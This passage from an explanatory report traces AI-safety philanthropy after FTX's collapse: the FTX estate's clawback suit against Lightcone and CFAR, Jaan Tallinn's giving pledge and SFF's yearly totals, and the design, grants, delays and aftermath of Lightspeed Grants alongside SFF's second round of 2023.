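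Lightcone mentioned the risk of a clawback in a public appeal, *Lightcone Infrastructure is looking for funding*. A reader warned that this could encourage someone to sue. Lightcone replied that it had discussed the matter with CFAR and did not think the disclosure changed the incentives much. FTX's estate tried to contact Lightcone in 2023, but every lawyer Habryka consulted advised him to wait before answering. He later called this "kind of a mistake".

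The FTX estate sued Lightcone and CFAR on May 13, 2024 (PacerMonitor, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al*, 2024), seeking $4.9 million. Lightcone settled for $1.7 million, which it said was about half of what it had received from the Future Fund, and spent about another 15 percent on legal fees.

Tallinn and SFF's parent organization, the Survival and Flourishing Corp, paid the $1.7 million settlement to FTX's estate, mostly as an advance on Lightcone's future grants. About $410,000 was new money for Lightcone. To recover the other $1.29 million, Tallinn would give Lightcone half of whatever SFF recommended until the recommendations totaled $2.58 million. SFF's 2024 grant to Lightcone was $513,500, exactly half of $1,027,000, so the deductions may already have begun.

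Lightcone was losing Open Philanthropy's support as well. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $2.96 million over two years, about a third less than in 2022. This included a $370,000 "exit grant", a last payment before the funding stopped, for work other than LessWrong and new projects. By late 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, would no longer accept recommendations to fund Lightcone. Lightcone blamed concern for Moskovitz's reputation. SFF could not easily make up the difference, because conflicts of interest had typically barred about half of its Recommenders from funding Lightcone.

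Moskovitz funded Lightcone again in 2026, when he joined Tallinn as a funder of SFF's main round. SFF lists $3,011,000 from him for Lightcone.

### Tallinn's pledge and SFF's yearly totals

In 2020 Tallinn, in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, made a public commitment covering the years 2020 to 2024. Each year he would give at least 20,000 times the lowest price that the cryptocurrency ether (ETH) reached that year. In 2022 the lowest price was $993.64, so he owed

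20,000 × $993.64 ≈ $19.9 million

Tallinn's obligation was based on ether's lowest price of the year, which protected him if the market crashed but automatically increased the obligation as ether recovered. He counted "endpoint grants", money that reaches the people who will use it, though his 2021 total included $1.9 million for organizations that pass money on.

SFF's yearly totals come from a copy of its homepage saved on Longterm Wiki's page *Survival and Flourishing Fund*. The totals include money from other donors and leave out what Tallinn gave outside SFF.

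| Year | Tallinn's commitment | Tallinn's giving | Organized by SFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $14.4 million | $22 million | $20 million |
| 2022 | $19.9 million | $23 million | $16 million |
| 2023 | $23.8 million | $44 million | $33 million |
| 2024 | $42 million | $51 million | $41 million |
| 2025 | pledge had ended | not reported | $35 million |

SFF had organized only $2 million in grants in 2019 and $5 million in 2020. Its yearly totals do not quite match the sums of its rounds (the two rounds of 2022, for example, add up to about $18 million), so SFF may count grants in the year it pays them.

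Tallinn gave only about $1 million more in 2022 than in 2021, so a large burst of emergency giving in the last weeks of the year is unlikely. His giving nearly doubled in 2023. Some grants came early, including most of the Speculation Grants, but total giving also rose. If he had only moved later grants forward to help stranded projects, later totals should have fallen. Instead, SFF's second round of 2023 came to $21.3 million, including Lightspeed Grants, and both Tallinn's giving and SFF's total rose again in 2024.

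It is harder to say how much of the 2023 increase was due to FTX. Tallinn usually gave more than he had promised, by 53 percent in 2021 and 16 percent in 2022. At those rates he would have given between $28 million and $36 million in 2023, so roughly $8 million to $16 million of his $44 million is unexplained. Some of that could be due to ChatGPT or to bookkeeping. In April 2022, *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* mentioned a large charitable project that he had left out of his figures and might report retroactively, either the next year or in 2024. He published his 2023 total in May 2024, so it may include money he had spent earlier.

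He also wrote in that overview that if ether held its price, his giving would exceed what the S-Process could handle. So he already expected to give more several months before FTX failed. In 2024 the pledge alone required $42 million, because ether's lowest price had risen to $2,100.

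## Lightspeed Grants and SFF's second round of 2023

By mid-2023 the shortage of money reached well beyond the projects FTX had stranded. The Long-Term Future Fund, which collects donations and makes grants for work on AI safety and other long-term risks, received an average of 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in the first months of 2023. It raised its funding bar at the end of 2022 because less money was available for such work. The fund's payout report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), estimated that the new bar would have excluded 28 percent of the grants the fund had made earlier in 2022.

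On July 3, 2023, the fund had $992,870.53 in reserve, about one month's spending. It had put on hold roughly the bottom 40 percent of the grants that cleared its new bar. Its managers wanted to spend $6.2 million over six months but expected only about $700,000 from individual donors. Open Philanthropy had promised two dollars for every dollar small donors gave, which would bring the total to $2.1 million and leave a gap of $4.1 million. Open Philanthropy had supplied about 45 percent of the fund's money in 2022, and the match was a step toward reducing that dependence.

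Applicants had trouble finding out how severe the funding shortage was. In *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency*, an AI alignment researcher recalled asking around for about six months and getting the impression that the crunch after FTX's collapse was temporary. Nobody said plainly that there were more good people than money to fund them. The researcher began a project expecting a grant, which then fell through.

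### A one-hour application

Lightcone Infrastructure opened Lightspeed Grants in early June 2023, with Tallinn as the main funder and a budget of $5 million. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* (2023), Habryka invited requests for $5,000 to $5 million and estimated that the application would take one or two hours. He was mainly looking for projects on AI risk, engineered pathogens, better reasoning by important decision-makers, and neglected questions that could change how people see the future. Applicants were to hear back within 60 days, around the start of August.

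Individuals could also apply. If a project had no charity behind it, a service called Hack Club Bank could act as its fiscal sponsor, receiving the grant on the project's behalf. SFF had left applicants to find their own charity, which ruled out many of the people the Future Fund had supported.

Habryka had evaluated grants for SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund for more than five years and thought it was possible to do better. Applicants could wait months for an answer, often without any updates. Donors added to the delay by playing what he called "donor-chicken", each waiting to see whether another would fund a project first. He also wanted to attract new donors, since interest in AI risk had recently grown and he expected many people to be looking for somewhere to give. These donors could read the applications, rely on Lightspeed's evaluators or bring their own, and pull out at the end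 if they didn't like the results.

The launch post does not mention FTX. Slow replies and hesitant donors were old problems, and a faster program would have been useful even if FTX had survived. Habryka did have the collapse in mind that year, though, and wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's report that "a pretty enormous number of good projects" could no longer afford their previous stipends. Stranded projects could apply to Lightspeed on the same terms as everyone else.

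Applicants who couldn't wait 60 days could ask for a venture grant, with an answer promised within 14 days. Venture grants were SFF's Speculation Grants under another name. Speculators could spend their existing budgets on Lightspeed applicants, and the round would score the grants afterward as usual. Habryka planned to recruit a separate group of venture grantmakers, but using SFF's speculators was quicker.

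### How the evaluators split the bill

About five evaluators drew curves for the applicants, much as in the S-Process, and funders decided how much money each evaluator could direct. The software then followed a different procedure:

1. It worked out what each evaluator would fund if nobody else were taking part.
2. Where several evaluators had paid for the same part of a project's budget, it gave each of them a partial refund.
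3. Each evaluator's refund went to whatever that person would fund next, regardless of what the others were doing.
4. It repeated these steps until the refunds were zero or very small.

If n evaluators overlap on an amount D, each gets back

D × (1 − 1/n)

In Habryka's example, four evaluators each give an organization $1,000. Each gets $750 back, and the organization receives $1,000 in total, $250 from each.

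Suppose Ruth and Omar have $300,000 each again. Ruth wants B to have $200,000 and would give the rest of her money to A. Omar wants to give C $100,000 first, then bring B up to $200,000, then return to C. On the first pass each pays B $200,000, so each gets $100,000 back. Ruth's refund goes to A and Omar's to C, and all three applicants end up with $200,000.

If Ruth and Omar had taken turns giving $1,000 at a time, as in the S-Process, Ruth would have started on B while Omar was still funding C. She would have given B $150,000 and he would have given it $50,000. A would have finished with $150,000 and C with $250,000. Lightspeed's method removes this penalty for being the most enthusiastic supporter of a project that others also like, which is close to what Zvi had wanted from SFF.

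Omar can still cheat by leaving B off his list if he guesses that Ruth will pay for it. C then gets $300,000 and A only $100,000. Habryka discussed this kind of gaming in a 2026 podcast with Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold Markets. He proposed letting the funders move last, so they could read the evaluators' reasoning and give less money to anyone who seemed to be gaming the process. The launch post described the method's assumptions as "somewhat dubious but probably not too terrible".

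### Six hundred requests

Lightspeed received about 600 requests. In a comment under *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency*, Habryka wrote that the default amounts applicants asked for added up to about $150 million, and the maximum amounts to $350 million. He had found $15 million to $20 million in grants that met the bar he had used in earlier SFF and Long-Term Future Fund decisions, and he thought he might have found another $5 million to $10 million with more time.

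This is one evaluator's judgment, and other funders had raised their standards since he formed his. Some of the projects he counted would probably not have met the Long-Term Future Fund's new standards. But Manifund, a regranting program, also saw more good projects than it had money for. It had received 60 requests in the previous month, and it reported in the same discussion that it had committed $670,000 of its $1.9 million and could productively distribute $10 million by the end of the year.

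Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million. That was nearly twice its original budget, but only about 6 percent of the default requests and between half and two-thirds of what Habryka had judged good enough.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists 95 Lightspeed grants, about half of them for less than $55,000. Many appear under a surname and a short description, such as "Krachun AI Safety Research" ($9,900) or "Jha Agent Foundations Research" ($100,400). The largest were $493,000 for the AI alignment group Orthogonal and $472,577 for FAR AI. Five grants were smaller than the $5,000 minimum request. One was $2,200 for Daniel Filan's podcast on AI risk, although the launch post had named an earlier $23,544 grant to Filan as a model of what Lightspeed wanted to fund. He may have found money elsewhere by then.

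The list has so many small grants to individuals that it looks more like the Future Fund's regranting than an SFF round. It also includes organizations that had received Future Fund money. ALTER, which had won nothing in the previous two SFF rounds, got $339,900, and the Legal Priorities Project got $302,900.

Lightspeed made its grants in two tranches. The entries in SFF's table add up to $5.67 million for 68 recipients in the first tranche and $3.95 million in the second, which added 27 new recipients. Habryka later recalled that Lightspeed had received more money after sending out decisions and had reversed some rejections. That money probably funded the second tranche, since the first is close to the $5 million he had announced. About $450,000 of the second tranche was not new money, because four recipients already had Speculation Grants larger than what the two programs were recommending.

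### Waiting for the money

Lightspeed's quick "venture grants" disappointed many applicants. On July 29, more than three weeks after applications closed, Lightspeed emailed over 200 people who had asked for one to say that the time for these grants had passed and that they were now in the main round. Habryka later wrote that everyone had heard within two weeks whether they would get a quick grant. That is hard to reconcile with the email, unless the applicants had received an earlier notice.

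Under the launch post, a commenter suggested "Quite Fast Grants" as a more accurate name. One applicant was approved within a week but was still waiting for the money two months later. Habryka replied that the legal and financial arrangements for venture grants had taken longer than planned, and he offered advances to anyone who needed one. The applicant cared less about speed than about reliability, because people make plans around a promised date.

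The main round came closer to its timetable. Habryka said most rejected applicants heard on time, and at least one rejection email went out on August 8. Successful applicants waited longer. Habryka had allowed about a week for the funders to decide how much to give and through which evaluators, but later expected this to take three weeks because Tallinn was busy with other opportunities and he had no easy way to reach him. Habryka had also made administrative mistakes because of the number of applications, and evaluators had to correct them. Another applicant thought Lightspeed had handled the delay much better than the Long-Term Future Fund usually did, because it had at least given people a clear date.

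### SFF's round alongside it

SFF was running its second round of 2023 (2023-H2) at the same time. Applications were due on June 27, and SFF's *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023) estimated that the round would distribute $9 million to $21 million by the end of September. Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute were the funders. None of the six Recommenders was an evaluator for Lightspeed.

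Lightspeed decided its grant amounts first, and SFF then used them as inputs to avoid overfunding applicants. The S-Process treated a Lightspeed grant like any other money an applicant already had.

SFF published the two programs' results together, at Tallinn's request:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Recommended by SFF's own round | $9.16 million |
| Recommended by Lightspeed | $9.62 million |
| Both programs together | $18.78 million |
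| Earlier grants, above the recommended amounts | $2.51 million |
| Total | $21.29 million |

The $2.51 million includes about $1.73 million in Speculation Grants that exceeded what their recipients were due. The other $777,000 is the difference between the $1 million that Tallinn granted on his own to the Tegmark group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the $223,000 that the round recommended for it.

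SFF's headline total for the round is slightly larger than the previous round's, but without Lightspeed and the earlier grants, the round was less than half the size of the previous one. Tallinn may have divided his usual sum between the two programs, since the $18.78 million they recommended together is not far from the $20.5 million that SFF had recommended in the first half of the year. But the launch post had given Lightspeed a budget of only $5 million, so almost half of its money was beyond the original plan.

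The largest amounts from SFF's own round went to the Center for AI Safety ($893,000), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience ($829,000) and SecureDNA ($803,000), which works on biosecurity. SecureBio, another biosecurity group, received $548,000. The Future of Life Institute contributed $1,548,000 to the round, half of it for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. AI Impacts and the Center for Election Science, which had both received Future Fund grants in the past, got $341,000 and $96,000 respectively.

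### Grants to companies

For-profit companies could apply to SFF for the first time in this round. They could ask for "non-dilutive" grants for philanthropic work, in which the funder takes no shares. Most or all of the money would come from Tallinn through Survival and Flourishing .Com, SFF's partner in the round, and none from the Future of Life Institute. Manifold Markets, a for-profit company, had received SFF money before, but under the old rules a charity must have accepted it on the company's behalf.

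SFF recommended only $513,206 through the new channel, for two recipients. It recommended $115,331 for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, in addition to $490,000 through SFF itself. The other $397,875 was for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which already had a Speculation Grant of $600,000. The new channel thus also helped organizations that were neither companies nor the kind of charity SFF usually funded, since the Action Fund is an advocacy group. Lightspeed, which had no rule against companies, recommended $41,000 for Amodo Design Ltd.

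### Two programs, one donor

A reader of Habryka's launch post was confused about how Lightspeed differed from SFF and asked whether it was worth applying to both. Tallinn was the main funder of each, they used about the same method, and Speculators paid for the quick grants in both.

Habryka answered that Lightspeed was a kind of spinoff from SFF, partly meant to create competition between ways of distributing money from Tallinn and other donors. None of its evaluators were from SFF's previous round or its next one, so he thought applying to both made "a pretty large difference".

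The results mostly support him. Eleven recipients got money from both programs, often in very different amounts:

| | Lightspeed | SFF's round |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | $16,154 | $893,000 |
| SecureDNA | $32,930 | $803,000 |
| Timaeus | $29,400 | $426,000 |
| Palisade Research | $401,627 | $164,000 |
| Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group | $231,500 | $12,000 |

An applicant that had relied on Lightspeed alone could have missed out on most of its funding. But the two funders disagreed less than the gaps between their grants suggest. SFF's Recommenders knew what Lightspeed had given, so they had less reason to support Palisade, and Lightspeed's evaluators may have left some of the larger organizations for SFF to fund.

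The two programs evaluated applicants separately but relied mostly on Tallinn's money. According to SFF's table, he funded all of Lightspeed's grants and 83 percent of those from SFF's own round, or 92 percent of the combined $18.78 million. If he had lost his fortune that summer, as Bankman-Fried had the previous November, both programs would have failed. Lightspeed's applicants also had to wait when he was busy.

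Lightspeed and SFF also recommended a combined $761,659 for the Long-Term Future Fund, whose shortage of money had started the year's search for donors. The amount was less than the fund spent in a month. It made the fund, which had been trying to rely less on Moskovitz's money, slightly more reliant on Tallinn's.

### What became of Lightspeed

Lightcone never ran a second round. It had paid the five evaluators $20,000 each and spent about eight months of staff time on the first, and Habryka thought that continuing would take around $500,000 a year. Open Philanthropy would not pay for it. Habryka got the strong impression that its staff considered his work on SFF and Lightspeed a waste of time, though he conceded that it was reasonable to think Tallinn was better placed to fund it. The lawsuit from FTX's estate made it even harder for Lightcone to run a program that handed out millions of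 dollars.

Habryka had mainly wanted to build something that donors other than Tallinn could use. In an exchange with Habryka on the EA Forum, Moskovitz agreed that the field needed more donors and accepted much of the blame for the time it had lost. He wrote that FTX's arrival had made the field seem to be finally getting several large funders, and that he had become fixated on the problem again after FTX collapsed.

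Lightcone tried again in 2026 with Lightcone Commons, a platform based on the software behind SFF and Lightspeed. Habryka told Chen that Lightspeed had been designed to appeal to applicants, but his priority now was explaining the process to donors. Tallinn and Moskovitz signed up for the first round, as did the Long-Term Future Fund, which planned to contribute about $2 million. Lightcone has since announced the first grants and hopes to hold a round every three months. This time it charges donors a 5 percent fee, keeping 3 percentage points and giving the evaluators 2. On a $20 million round, Lightcone's share could be as much as $600,000, more than Habryka had thought he would need to keep Lightspeed going for a year.
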